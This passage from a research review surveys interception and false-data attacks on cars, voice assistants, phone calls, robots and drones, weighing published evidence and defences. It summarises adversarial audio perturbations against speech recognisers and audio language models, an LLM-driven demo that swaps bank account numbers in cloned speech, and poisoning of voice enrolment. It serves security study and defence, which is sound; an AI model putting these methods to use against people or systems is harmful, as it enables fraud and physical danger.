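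The table does not establish that overwriting the output moved the steering more than the other attacks did. The standard deviation for this attack is almost as large as the mean, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.23 to 1.22, includes the average for every attack on the image except added noise. Overwriting the output is also the only attack whose steering deviation the paper does not mark as statistically different from normal driving. Nguyen and colleagues describe its effect as a steady bias, but the wide spread suggests that the effect varied greatly from run to run.

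The perturbations were also large enough for anyone looking at the picture to notice. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the budget allowed each pixel to change by about 57 levels. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far a faint perturbation would have moved the steering.

Nguyen and colleagues' main proposal is that a monitoring program could identify each type of attack by the "fingerprint" it leaves across the three measurements. A large steering error with normal timing would point to an altered command. A steering error with a surge in processing time and a falling frame rate would point to a perturbation computed in many rounds. A falling frame rate with little steering error would point to denial of service, an attack that delays or blocks data instead of falsifying it.

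The ten-round perturbation is detectable largely because the experimenters computed it on the car's own processor, which caused a surge in processing time. An attacker who used separate hardware would not cause this surge.

Some of the other fingerprints are hard to tell apart. Overwriting the model's output, replacing the image and projecting false lane lines all produced a clear steering error with little change in timing. A monitor could detect overwritten output by comparing the command that reaches the motors with the original, but the other two attacks would still look alike, and a sharp bend in the road might look similar too. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a monitor or measure how often one would raise a false alarm.

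One of the timing results is also unreliable. The average increase of 1,317% for delayed frames has a confidence interval that runs from well below zero to 3,738%, yet the paper marks the increase as highly significant. The drop in frame rate was much more consistent, so it is better evidence of the effect of delay.

The cars' built-in safety limits sometimes intervened. Altered outputs that deviated by more than 50% triggered more cautious driving in 1.8% of trials, and dropped frames triggered emergency procedures in 2.1%. Ten runs per attack could not produce a nonzero share below 10%, so these percentages must come from a larger set of trials. They suggest that the limits rarely stopped an attack, although a production car would probably have stricter ones.

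The attacker starts inside the car's software, so the experiments don't test the security of the camera link or the control network. They also don't test the fusion argument, since they use only one camera.

Speed may matter even more, because a faster car travels further before the next steering command can correct a false one. The small cars drove at one to two metres a second. At 1.5 metres a second, a car moves about 8 centimetres between commands, while at motorway speed it would move about 1.5 metres. But a fast car can't safely turn its wheels as sharply, and its software may refuse a sudden steering command. Above three metres a second, the small cars' normal steering became so unsteady that the effects of an attack were harder to distinguish.

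The small cars also had no driver. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023) attacked the camera-based adaptive cruise control of a production system, partly in simulation. Its tests included both automatic emergency braking and a driver who could intervene, and it emphasises the role of both in preventing harm. Neither Peri and Wool nor Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack against such safeguards.

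### Lidar and radar data on the wire

Researchers have tampered with lidar data on a vehicle-type network, but the published tests are more limited than those on cameras. In *Effect of DoS Attack into LiDAR Ethernet* (2024), Kim, Oh and colleagues flooded the Ethernet link of a real Velodyne lidar with meaningless values to disrupt the sensor's service. They did not try to make a particular false object appear.

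Marazzi and colleagues consider more precise changes. They assume an attacker who already has access to the vehicle's network and can send a false lidar scan, replay an old one, or add objects to a scan or remove them. To test a method of detecting such changes, they altered scans from KITTI, a public collection of recorded driving data. They did not intercept a live link, and no vehicle reacted to the altered scans.

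This literature can blur the distinction between tampering with the data and spoofing the sensor. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes sensor attacks as typically occurring "within the vehicle's communication channel", but one of its examples is a physical spoofing attack that captures the lidar's signal, delays it and plays it back so that the sensor itself measures wrongly.

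Hallyburton and Pajic provide the best evidence of what altered lidar data can do to a vehicle, although they changed the data inside the sensor before it reached the network. A coded light signal activated malware that was already in place. They developed the malware in a closed test environment with technical support from the lidar's manufacturer, so the experiment does not reveal a flaw in the sensors on sale. The driving software received data in the normal format and on time. An attacker on the cable who could make the same changes quickly enough should therefore get the same result, but nobody seems to have demonstrated this on a moving vehicle. Where the data is changed matters for defence, because a compromised sensor could attach a valid authentication tag to its own false data.

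No published test appears to have altered radar data on the wire. The known attacks send false radio signals to the sensor. In *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (2021), the attackers used their own radar to make the victim's sensor detect a phantom vehicle ahead that seemed to brake hard or accelerate. They had to falsify distance and speed together so that the phantom moved like a real vehicle. Someone altering the radar's data on the wire would also have to keep distance and speed consistent, but would not need to synchronise a transmitter with the victim's radar.

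## Speech channels: voice assistants and telephone calls

Speech passes through several stages before it reaches a person or a speech recogniser, a program that turns sound into text. A microphone turns the sound into a voltage, an amplifier strengthens it, and a converter samples it, usually at least 16,000 times a second. A codec then compresses the samples to save bandwidth, and a decoder at the far end rebuilds the sound. Most codecs are lossy, meaning they discard detail that people are unlikely to hear. Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) list Opus and G.711 as the codecs for internet calls, and Opus for voice notes in messaging apps, in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*.

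*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (Li, Kim and Sy, 2021) describes how an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, waits for the word "Alexa", records the command that follows and sends it to Amazon's servers. The servers turn the command into text and pass the request to a *skill*, an add-on service that might order a taxi or lock a door. The skill replies in text, which the servers convert to speech and send back to the Echo to play. The connection is encrypted, but an eavesdropper can sometimes infer the command from the pattern of the traffic.

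### Commands played in the room

Many attacks on voice assistants are physical spoofing, in which the attacker plays a command that the microphone picks up, perhaps one that people can't hear or understand. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), researchers played perturbed sound from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the recording to a language model that accepts audio. The attack worked only when they had prepared the perturbation to withstand distortion.

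An attacker may not need a perturbation. Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022), in *Alexa Versus Alexa*, made an Echo act on commands in audio that it was playing itself, using ordinary computer-generated speech. When they also exploited two further flaws, the Echo carried out 99% of the commands correctly. Hidden adversarial commands worked too rarely to be reliable. Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity.

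A spoofed command may alert the user because the Echo still answers it out loud. An interceptor takes part in the conversation and can change both the user's request and the answer. Esposito and colleagues also combined the two, using spoofed commands to open a skill that posed as Alexa and answered the user's later questions.

### A device between the user and Alexa

Mitev, Miettinen and Sadeghi (2019), in *Alexa Lied to Me*, intercepted whole conversations with Alexa without accessing its internet connection. They assumed that the Echo had no exploitable flaws and that its traffic was properly encrypted. Their attacker controls a hacked device near the Echo, such as a cheap security camera with a microphone and loudspeaker, and has a malicious skill active on the user's account.

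When the user says "Alexa", the attacker's device masks the rest of the command with noise that the Echo's microphone picks up but people can't hear. It records the command at the same time, then uses another inaudible signal to open the malicious skill. If the attacker needs a believable answer, the device sends the recorded command to Amazon and receives the real reply. The skill then gives the user an altered version in Alexa's normal voice.

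In one test, a user asked Alexa to lock the front door and heard the usual confirmation, but the smart lock never received the command. The same method left a home alarm off. Neither case required an adversarial perturbation, because Alexa correctly recognized the command that reached it.

Mitev and colleagues tried the attack on ten popular skills and two for home security. It succeeded 75% of the time, while the same skills started correctly in 87% of trials without an attack. They doubt that users would notice such a small drop in reliability, but they didn't test this on unsuspecting users. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019), a survey of 237 people, gives their view some support because respondents often mistook third-party skills for functions of Alexa itself. Frequent users were more likely to make this mistake.

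The attack has a short range of at most 140 centimetres, where masking succeeded in only 60% of trials. With the small loudspeaker of an actual security camera, masking worked only up to about 15 centimetres. Loud background noise could also defeat the attack. Some replies are hard to fake convincingly because the attacker lacks the necessary information. If the user asks Alexa to close the last lock they used, for instance, the attacker doesn't know which lock to name.

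Encrypting the link doesn't prevent this attack, as with other physical spoofing. Mitev and colleagues suggest microphones that don't respond to ultrasound, or a circuit that detects speech carried on an ultrasonic signal and silences it. Both would require new hardware in existing devices, so the researchers also propose a separate monitor that raises an alarm when it detects unusually strong ultrasound. Alexa could also ignore commands that follow very loud noise, and announce which skill it has opened.

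Another weakness is that a skill's code runs on a server outside the Alexa service, and its developer can change it after Amazon has approved the skill. Amazon could require developers to host this code on its own cloud service, which it already recommends, and to get approval for every change, though Mitev and colleagues concede that this would be costly and restrictive. In *SkillFence*, Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022) instead propose using a person's activity on related websites and phone apps to work out which skills they intend to use, and letting only those run. This should help against a malicious skill that the user has never chosen, provided the record of their activity is genuine.

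### Changing a bank account number during a call

On a telephone call, the attacker may have to fool a person. *Audio-jacking* (Lee, 2024), an IBM demonstration, put a program between two speakers. The program transcribed each sentence and gave the text to a language model told to replace any bank account number the speaker gave. If the model changed nothing, the program played the original recording. Otherwise it generated the new sentence in a clone of the speaker's voice prepared in advance.

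Most of the call therefore stayed genuine, which Lee considers harder to detect than a fully faked call. The language model could also use context, for example to identify "it" as the account number when someone asked "Could you repeat it?" Lee says that three seconds of recorded speech is enough to clone a voice and that most of the work went into capturing the audio and feeding it to the models.

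The program still had to wait for a language model and a speech generator on remote computers. It covered the delay with phrases the other speaker had never said, such as "give me one second to look it up". Lee expects that enough local computing power would nearly remove the delay. The other main limit was the cloned voice, which had to match the speaker's tone and pace. Conversations that follow a set procedure would also be harder to manipulate.

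Lee reports no success rate, measured delay or results from listeners who didn't know about the experiment. The demonstration shows that the parts work together but is weak evidence of how often people would be fooled. The attacker also needs access to the call, for example through malware on a phone or a compromised internet calling service.

### False speech inside a desk telephone

In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) used radio signals to eavesdrop on audio circuits and, in one case, to alter what a listener heard by putting false speech into a call at the telephone itself. Components such as amplifiers don't respond in exact proportion to their input, so they can mix an outside radio signal with the audio and send out a faint radio copy of the conversation. The same imperfection lets an outsider add sound to the circuit.

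In the desk-telephone case, an employee was on a call with a manager while the attacker's equipment stood in the hallway, 50 centimetres from the telephone and behind a 20-centimetre-thick wall. The equipment picked up the manager's voice and, when it detected certain words, generated a false reply in a clone of that voice in real time. It then injected the reply into the employee's headset.

Yan and colleagues measured the quality of the false speech with the short-time objective intelligibility score, a computed estimate of how understandable speech is. The score differed by only 0.071 on average between the manager's original speech and the injected version. This suggests the words were clear, but no listener judged whether the voice or the reply was believable. The attack as described also adds speech without removing what the manager really says, so it gives less control than Lee's program.

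The study's longest range, 30 metres, was for eavesdropping on headphones with a stronger transmitter. It doesn't apply to the altered telephone call.

Encrypting the call wouldn't help, because the false speech enters after the telephone has decrypted the audio. Yan and colleagues say that shielding and filters weaken the effect, though a more powerful transmitter can compensate. Twisting the two wires of an audio cable together helps because the interference in neighbouring twists tends to cancel out. In a test on a USB speaker, twisted wires reduced the leaked signal by 10.7 decibels, to about a twelfth of its power. In a simulation, an outside signal produced up to 20 decibels less current in twisted wires. Other proposals include detecting unexpected radio signals and checking the audio for consistency.

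### Perturbing speech before it arrives

An attacker who replaces a phrase has time to pause. A faint perturbation has to match the sound it accompanies, and an ordinary search for one takes so long that, in live speech, the sound has already passed. An interceptor on a digital link could delay the audio, but people in a conversation would notice a long delay. A universal perturbation needs no new search, but a defender who knows the pattern may be able to subtract it.

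Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021), in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, dealt with the timing problem by predicting ahead. Theirs is a privacy tool, which plays a quiet sound in a room so that eavesdropping software can't transcribe a conversation. At time t, a neural network h takes the last two seconds of speech and produces a perturbation v for a later interval:

v(from t + δ to t + δ + r) = h(speech from t − 2 to t), with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε.

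Here δ is the time allowed for recording, computing and playing the sound, and r is how long the perturbation lasts. Both were half a second. The bound ε limits the sound to about the loudness of a quiet air conditioner. The network produces a pattern that should disrupt recognition across the range of sounds likely to follow, because there are too many possible next words to predict the exact ones.

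They measured the effect by the word error rate, which is

(words substituted + words omitted + words inserted) ÷ words spoken.

The word error rate can exceed 100%, because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said. The results below are for DeepSpeech, an older speech recogniser whose internals the researchers knew.

| Sound added to the speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
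| Random noise of the same strength | 12.8% |
| Perturbation computed from past speech without prediction | 20.5% |
| Predicted perturbation | 80.2% |
| Perturbation computed with the whole recording available | 100.9% |

The comparison favoured the method without prediction, because Chiquier and colleagues scored its result as if it had been ready in time, even though its search took more than three seconds for two seconds of speech. Their own network took 14 milliseconds. When they swapped perturbations between speakers, the error rate fell from 80.2% to 35.0%, so the network was adapting its perturbations to the speech it received. People who transcribed the same speech made only 4% more errors.

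The effect was smaller on wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser the network had not been trained to disrupt. The error rate of wav2vec 2.0 rose from 3.8% to 28.0%. Using a noise remover or retraining a recogniser on perturbed speech reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

The tool makes a transcript wrong but doesn't control which words appear in it. Making a recogniser output a particular sentence is harder, especially when the attacker doesn't yet know what the speaker will say. Time is also a problem for other privacy tools. *ClearMask* (2025), a paper on protecting voices against cloning, notes that live calls leave too little time to optimise the protection.

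### Compression removes some perturbations

A perturbation on a telephone call also has to survive the network. *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021) identifies lossy codecs, lost packets and jitter (variation in when packets arrive) as the main obstacles. But altered speech in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) remained effective over a cellular network.

Compression can serve as a deliberate defence, because a codec may discard the faint detail that the perturbation depends on. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) tested this with MP3 and AMR, a codec designed for speech. The researchers made five perturbed versions of each of 100 recordings, each intended to make DeepSpeech transcribe a randomly chosen phrase. They compressed these 500 versions before giving them to DeepSpeech.

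| Compression | Word error rate without attack | Word error rate with attack | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 128.7% | 92.45% |
| AMR | 48.8% | 66.6% | 0% |
| MP3 | 40.0% | 78.0% | 0% |

The 0% means that no transcript matched the attacker's phrase exactly, but the recogniser did not necessarily recover the original sentence, and the error rate remained at least 66.6%. AMR also made the recogniser noticeably worse on unaltered speech. For a voice assistant, a garbled command is probably safer than one the attacker chose, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

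Das and colleagues tested only perturbations that did not account for compression. They considered an attack that accounted for it too slow and unreliable at the time. *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) also found that compression reduced errors on perturbed speech but did not fully restore the correct transcript. MP3 made recognition worse on speech with ordinary background noise.

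Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, compared these older codecs with neural ones. A neural codec has an encoder that turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds it. In between, the codec rounds each list to the nearest entry in a fixed table, called a codebook. It then rounds what was left over, using another codebook, and repeats. If r₁ is the encoder's output and Qₖ picks the nearest entry in codebook k, then

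qₖ = Qₖ(rₖ) and rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ.

The decoder rebuilds the sound from q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N. With a small N, the codec removes a lot of fine detail, which can include both the perturbation and parts of the speech. With a large N, it tends to keep both.

An attack designed without accounting for the codec raised the word error rate of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, from 5.3% to 38.5%. MP3 and Opus lowered the rate to about 19%, and the neural codecs lowered it to between 9% and 11%. On wav2vec 2.0, the same type of attack produced an error rate of 10.1%. MP3 and Opus raised this to about 17%, so the compression caused more errors than the perturbation. The neural codecs lowered it to between 5% and 6%.

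In these tests, Opus ran at only 4.5 kilobits per second and MP3 at 8. Real audio channels run at 16 to 192, according to Roh and colleagues, so the results don't show how much protection a normal call gets from its codec.

The best neural settings lost most of their advantage when Prescott and colleagues tested attacks that accounted for the codec, and Roh and colleagues also conclude that lossy compression is not a reliable defence. A defender who still wants to use it should compress the audio just before the recogniser, after any link where an attacker could alter it. Compression does not protect against Lee's cloned sentences, because codecs are designed to preserve clear speech.

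### Checking the voice samples used for enrolment

Banks and voice assistants can use speaker verification, which checks a person's identity by their voice. The user first records a few sentences, and a neural network turns each into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The system stores the average of these vectors and compares it with the vector of a new recording at a later login.

In *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, Li, Baird and Lin (2022) tested an attacker who intercepts a user's enrolment recordings and replaces half of them with recordings of the attacker's own voice. The stored average then lies between the two voices, and both the user and the attacker may be able to log in. The recordings contain no adversarial perturbation.

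A simple calculation shows why this can work. Such systems often compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the victim's and attacker's vectors have equal length and similarity c, the similarity of each to their average is

√((1 + c)/2).

Even if c is 0, the result is about 0.71. Whether that is enough to log in depends on the system's threshold.

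The attacker got into between 88% and 99.7% of the targeted accounts, depending on the model and data. Li and colleagues also poisoned the data used to train the underlying network, but this added little on average and sometimes lowered the success rate, so interception during enrolment was enough on its own. They studied how Alexa and Siri enrol users but ran the attacks on public voice recordings and research models, so the success rates don't apply directly to those products.

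Their defence, Guardian, looks for signs that an account contains two people's voices. It takes a 512-number feature vector from each of two recordings and arranges them in a 32 × 32 grid, alternating rows from the two vectors. This lets a small neural network compare corresponding parts of the vectors using two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Two further layers turn the result into a probability that someone has attacked the account.

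At enrolment, a separate detector first looks for computer-generated voices. Guardian then pairs the recordings at random, checks each pair and combines the results into one decision. If either check finds a problem, the system suspends the enrolment so that a person can investigate.

Attacked accounts are rare, so ordinary data would contain too few of them to train a network well. Li and colleagues trained several speaker models with different victims and pooled the attacked accounts into a more balanced training set. Guardian distinguished attacked accounts from normal ones about 95% of the time, compared with about 60% for earlier methods.

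Even with that accuracy, Guardian could raise many false alarms. If one enrolment in 1,000 is under attack and Guardian wrongly flags 5% of honest users, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches. A flag would therefore be a better reason to ask for new recordings than to refuse an account.

### Confirmation over a second channel

Lee advises people to paraphrase and repeat sensitive details when something sounds wrong. This may expose a clumsy change, but the same attacker also intercepts the repeated words.

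Some encrypted telephone systems have a similar built-in check. Each telephone computes a short code from the encryption keys, and the callers read their codes aloud. If an attacker has set up a separate encrypted connection with each caller, the codes should differ. The check depends on each caller recognising the other's voice. *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (Shirvanian and Saxena, 2014) showed that an attacker could exploit this by imitating the voice reading the code.

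A safer check uses a channel that the attacker is unlikely to control. Before sending money, a customer could look up the account number in the recipient's verified online account or ask for it in person. Calling back from the same phone doesn't help if the phone contains the malware. For a smart lock, the user can look at the door or check the lock's own app. Alexa's app also keeps a full history of commands, but Mitev and colleagues think few people would look there because the history is deep in the settings.

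In *CallShield* (2026), the two parties agree on a secret key over a second channel before the call, for example when a customer registers with a bank, so the caller doesn't have to confirm each detail afterwards. The caller's system uses the key to hide an authentication signal in the speech, and the receiver can check that signal. The design is meant to detect impostors who pretend to call from a bank or a trusted contact, including those who replay audio from an earlier genuine call. To catch a single altered account number in an otherwise genuine call, the signal would also have to depend on the words spoken.

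## Robots, drones and teleoperated machines

Someone operating a robot from another building often can't check its data over a second channel, as a caller can with a doubtful account number, because everything they know about the robot arrives over the same link that carries their commands.

The link between a robot and its operator or control program carries commands to the robot and returns sensor data such as joint angles, position and video. If an attacker alters only the commands, the sensor data show that the robot is moving wrongly. An attacker who also alters the sensor data can hide the wrong movement.

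### Hiding the effect from the operator

Take a robot that moves along a line, starting from position x = 0. The operator's command u sets its speed, so dx/dt = u. Suppose an attacker multiplies every command by a factor β and divides every reported position by the same factor. The robot now moves at speed βu, but the operator receives x̃ = x/β, and

dx̃/dt = βu/β = u.

This equation describes a robot that nobody has tampered with. If β is ½, an operator who commands the robot to move one metre forward sees a reported movement of one metre, but the robot has moved only half a metre. A program that only compares the commands with the reported positions cannot detect the attack.

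Ueda and Blevins (2024), in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, tested false data injection on an industrial arm that was drawing a smiley face. When they altered only the commands, cutting them to a quarter, a detector estimated the factor and corrected for it. The arm still drew the face, with an average error of 2.3 millimetres instead of the usual 1.7. When they altered the commands and the sensor feedback consistently, the detector failed to detect the attack.

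Ueda and Kwon (2024), in *Perfectly Undetectable Reflection and Scaling False Data Injection Attacks via Affine Transformation*, did the same to a TurtleBot 3, a small wheeled research robot. The data reaching its controller showed it following the planned path while it actually drove a mirror image or a half-size copy of that path. An overhead camera recorded where it went. The attacker had to control both streams, but needed to know only the general form of the robot's equations of motion and its starting position and direction.

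*Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System* (Kwon, Kawase and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that depends on symmetries in how the machine moves. The researchers linked a robot arm in Atlanta to an identical one in Tokyo, which copied the operator's movements and sent back forces so the operator could feel when it hit something. An arm swinging left obeys the same equations as one swinging right, so mirrored data looked normal at both ends. Swapping up and down would have exposed the attack, because gravity pulls in only one direction. The researchers simulated the attacker inside their own control software, so they did not test how an outsider would gain access to the link.

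Homomorphic encryption on a control link lets a controller do arithmetic on numbers without decrypting them, but it also lets someone without the key change those numbers in predictable ways. A message authentication code on each transmission would reveal the change.

Ueda and Kwon propose a different check. The robot computes a "signature" from its true position and sends it along with the other data. The controller computes the signature again from the position it received and compares the two. The function must not share the symmetries that the attacker exploits. For example, x² + y² would be useless, because a mirrored position gives the same value, and halving every distance divides the value by exactly four, which the attacker can undo. They instead use

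Φ(x, y) = x⁴ + y⁴ + (x − 50xy)² + (xy − 5y)².

The signature function is never negative and equals zero at the origin, so an attacker can't add a constant to it unnoticed. Its mixed terms make mirrored and rescaled positions give values that no simple multiplication can correct. In the experiments, the two signatures clearly differed under both attacks. An attacker who collects enough readings can eventually estimate the function, so operators would have to change it often. The robot and the controller must also share the function's secret coefficients, and if they can share a secret, they could use a message authentication code, which is much harder to forge.

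### The Raven II surgical robot

Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015), in *To Make a Robot Secure*, attacked the Raven II, a two-armed surgical robot that universities use for research. A surgeon controls it from a console, which may be far away and connected over the public internet. The researchers put a computer between the console and the robot, then asked engineering students to do a simplified surgical training exercise, moving three rubber blocks from one side of a pegboard to the other. Twenty students took part, but the individual tests were much smaller.

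In one test, the computer delayed the messages by varying amounts. Three people took the following times, in seconds, to finish the exercise:

| Delay | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 | 65 |
| Around 100 ms | 100 | 100 | 137 |
| 0–200 ms | 118 | 72 | 292 |
| 100–250 ms | 520 | 87 | 555 |
| 100–500 ms | 361 | 154 | 350 |
| 400–600 ms | 248 | 620 | 261 |
| 300–700 ms | 632 | 745 | 229 |

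Bonaci and colleagues put the average slowdown at five times, but the average times in their table are 46 seconds without a delay and 310 with one, which is nearly seven times as long. Both figures are rough, because the same delay affected the three people very differently. A delay of 100 to 250 milliseconds added about eight minutes for two of them and less than one for the third. Ten people also rated the difficulty of each version. Their ratings differed between delay and no delay, but did not distinguish one type of delay from another.

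Missing commands impaired the robot less. It was still usable, though hard to control, when just over half of the individual commands were missing, and almost unusable when 90% were missing.

The researchers also altered the commands themselves, changing the arms' movements or reversing the grippers. Four of the five people in this test seemed to notice. They still finished the exercise, and they adjusted within about a second and a half even when the attack completely inverted both arms. Random mixtures of changes caused more trouble, such as dropped blocks and arms leaving the permitted area. Small changes in position were the hardest to notice.

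The students knew an attack might come, and a surgeon who wasn't expecting one might react more slowly. A second of wrong movement also matters more inside a patient than on a pegboard. The students could correct their movements because they saw genuine video. Bonaci and colleagues expect falsified video or touch feedback to be harder to produce, given the amount of data, but also harder to notice. In their experiments, they delayed the feedback but did not falsify it.

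To protect patients from faults, the Raven II halts itself if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. An attacker who could read the traffic and insert a single forged command could trigger this emergency stop without intercepting the operator's commands. Repeating the forged command could keep the robot from restarting, which gave an attacker an easy way to interrupt an operation.

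The robot accepted commands from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues consider an easily fixed oversight. They recommend, at a minimum, authenticating every message. Staff at both ends could agree on a secret key by telephone, so it need not travel over the link it protects. They also suggest limiting the rate at which the robot carries out commands, and raising an alarm when two streams of commands seem to be arriving at once. Encryption added no noticeable processor load and used about three megabytes of memory, although they measured this on a separate computer. They thought encrypting the video might be too slow.

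None of these measures stops an interceptor from holding back genuine messages, so the delays that slowed the three people down so much would work just as well on an authenticated link.

### ROS, ROS 2 and the factory test

The Raven II's software includes the Robot Operating System (ROS), which many other robots use. Despite its name, ROS is mainly a way for a robot's programs to pass messages to each other. One program publishes messages on a named topic, such as speed commands, and every program subscribed to that topic receives them.

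The original ROS has no security by default. Carr, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Digital Twins of Robotic Systems to Compromise Security and Safety*, point out that any computer on the same local network can subscribe to a topic. They intercepted the messages between a simulated robot and the real one that was supposed to copy it. In their industrial arm example, the real arm kept turning in one direction whatever the simulated arm did. They give no success rates or measurements, so the study shows the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

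ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, sends its messages through an existing communication standard that supports authentication, access control and encryption. A set of tools called Secure ROS 2 turns these features on. They are off by default, according to the ROS 2 documentation and the ROS developers' design document *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*. A robot running ROS 2 is therefore not necessarily better protected than one running the original.

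In *Can ROS be used securely in industry?*, Mayoral-Vilches, Pinzger and colleagues (2020) carried out a red-team exercise on ROS-Industrial, a version of ROS for factories. In such exercises, security researchers play attackers with specific goals. The team set up a largely simulated assembly line with six identical robot arms and followed official recommendations for protecting it. Their goals were to control or disrupt both the ROS network and the robots.

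In the interception scenario, the attacker already controlled one machine on the network and used it to get between the central control station and a station that ran one of the robots. Neither station could tell that its traffic was being rerouted. The attack met both goals and compromised five of the six arms. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues add that an attacker in this position could replay old data to the operator while sending new commands to the machines, but they do not report testing whether this would fool an operator.

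The arm that the team failed to take over was not connected to ROS, and its controller ran a commercial protection program. The team did take over a second arm outside the ROS network, which had no such program. Two more arms had the program but were connected to ROS, and the team still reached them because the false commands came from control stations that the program had learned to trust. A single arm is little evidence of how well the program works, and two of the researchers worked for the company that sells it. Its failure when the attacker controlled a trusted sender is the more useful result.

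### False data on a secured link

Secure ROS 2 should defeat the interceptor in the factory test, because a message altered on the network would fail authentication. Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, avoided this check by altering the data inside the robot's own software, before the robot published them. Secure ROS 2 then encrypted and authenticated the false data.

The researchers used a Franka Emika robotic arm assigned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. They ran the task 100 times with Secure ROS 2 and 100 times without. Every time, the arm followed the attacker's commands while the operator's display showed it doing its assigned job. The attack added about 3 milliseconds of jitter (the paper's figures vary from 2 to 4), which is small compared with the 33 milliseconds between readings. The false readings also got past four detectors in most attempts,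 including 87% of attempts against the strongest detector, a small machine-learning model trained on genuine readings.

The 87% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A more sensitive detector might have caught more of the attacks but stopped legitimate robots more often.

The attack also requires that the attacker's code is already running on the victim's computer and that whoever checks the robot's work has no independent view of it. The code could get there if someone installed a compromised third-party package. Shen and colleagues found that about 10% of downloads of ready-made ROS software packages came from outside the main verified publishers, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that any of those packages were malicious. One camera outside the attacker's control would have shown the arm doing the wrong thing. The researchers could fake a still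 picture of the finished task but considered it impractical to fake several live camera feeds at once.

As with malware inside a lidar, authentication shows who sent the data but not whether the data are true. Shen and colleagues reported the problem to the ROS 2 developers, who acknowledged it and discussed it at a management committee meeting. Under the proposed remedy, trusted hardware at the sensor signs each reading together with a counter that only goes up, so that software further along cannot forge a reading or reuse an old one.

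This would expose the false readings but not stop the false commands. To stop those, the arm's controller would also have to check that each command came from the right program, which would work only if the attacker could not tamper with that program or its key.

### Drones and other mobile robots

Many drones exchange messages with their operators using a protocol called MAVLink. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes it as the common interface of PX4 and ArduPilot, two major open-source autopilots. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), MAVLink has more than 300 commands, including ones that change the route or release a parachute. Each message contains a checksum, a number computed from its contents. The checksum catches accidental errors but not forgery, because an attacker can compute a correct checksum for a false message.

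The first version of MAVLink has no authentication or encryption, and the second makes signing optional, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026). *CVE-2026-1579* (2026), in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the missing authentication as critical. Unless the owner of a PX4 drone has turned signing on, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send the drone any command, including one that gives direct access to its onboard computer. PX4 recommends signing on every link except USB, according to *ICSA-26-090-02*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

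Researchers have sent false commands to real drones. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study in which forged messages could take over or disrupt a drone in flight, and a later one in which forged messages could disable a drone's mission or leave it hovering. In *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones* (2026), researchers sent false coordinates and waypoints to a drone they had built, and it departed from its expected behaviour.

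That paper calls this a man-in-the-middle attack, but it describes only sending false commands and does not mention blocking the operator's genuine ones. If genuine commands still get through, the operator can try to correct the drone's course, and the drone may receive contradictory commands that a monitor could detect. The same researchers also replayed sensor readings and commands recorded on another mission. This caused detectable inconsistencies, probably because a recording of one flight rarely fits another.

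The evidence is weaker for attacks on the data sent back to the operator. *Security and Privacy in the Age of Drones* (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) explains that a typical drone sends compressed video to the pilot's screen and receives the pilot's joystick movements as commands. An attacker who could alter the video might influence how the pilot flies instead of controlling the drone directly. None of these flight tests altered the video or showed an operator a false position while the drone flew somewhere else. Yoon and colleagues altered the images that guided a drone, but in a simulator and with no human pilot.

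Surveys list many more possible attacks. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) includes altered telemetry, false commands passed between drones in a swarm, and commands captured on one link and replayed on another. These are reasonable inferences from how the links work, but listing an attack is not evidence that anyone has carried it out.

In *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), Sabouri reviewed 130 publications but found only a handful of experiments that apply directly to four-legged robots. Much of the rest concerns cars, drones and factory robots. Sabouri warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a robot miss its footing on stairs, but also gives 50 to 200 milliseconds as acceptable for ordinary handheld control. These figures are consistent only if the danger is limited to stairs and similar manoeuvres, and experiments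 are still needed to show how often a delayed link would cause a fall. For humanoids, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, in *Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (2025), knew of no major publicly documented cyberattack, and they describe interception of one manufacturer's ROS-based robots as a theoretical exposure.

### Forgery without machine learning

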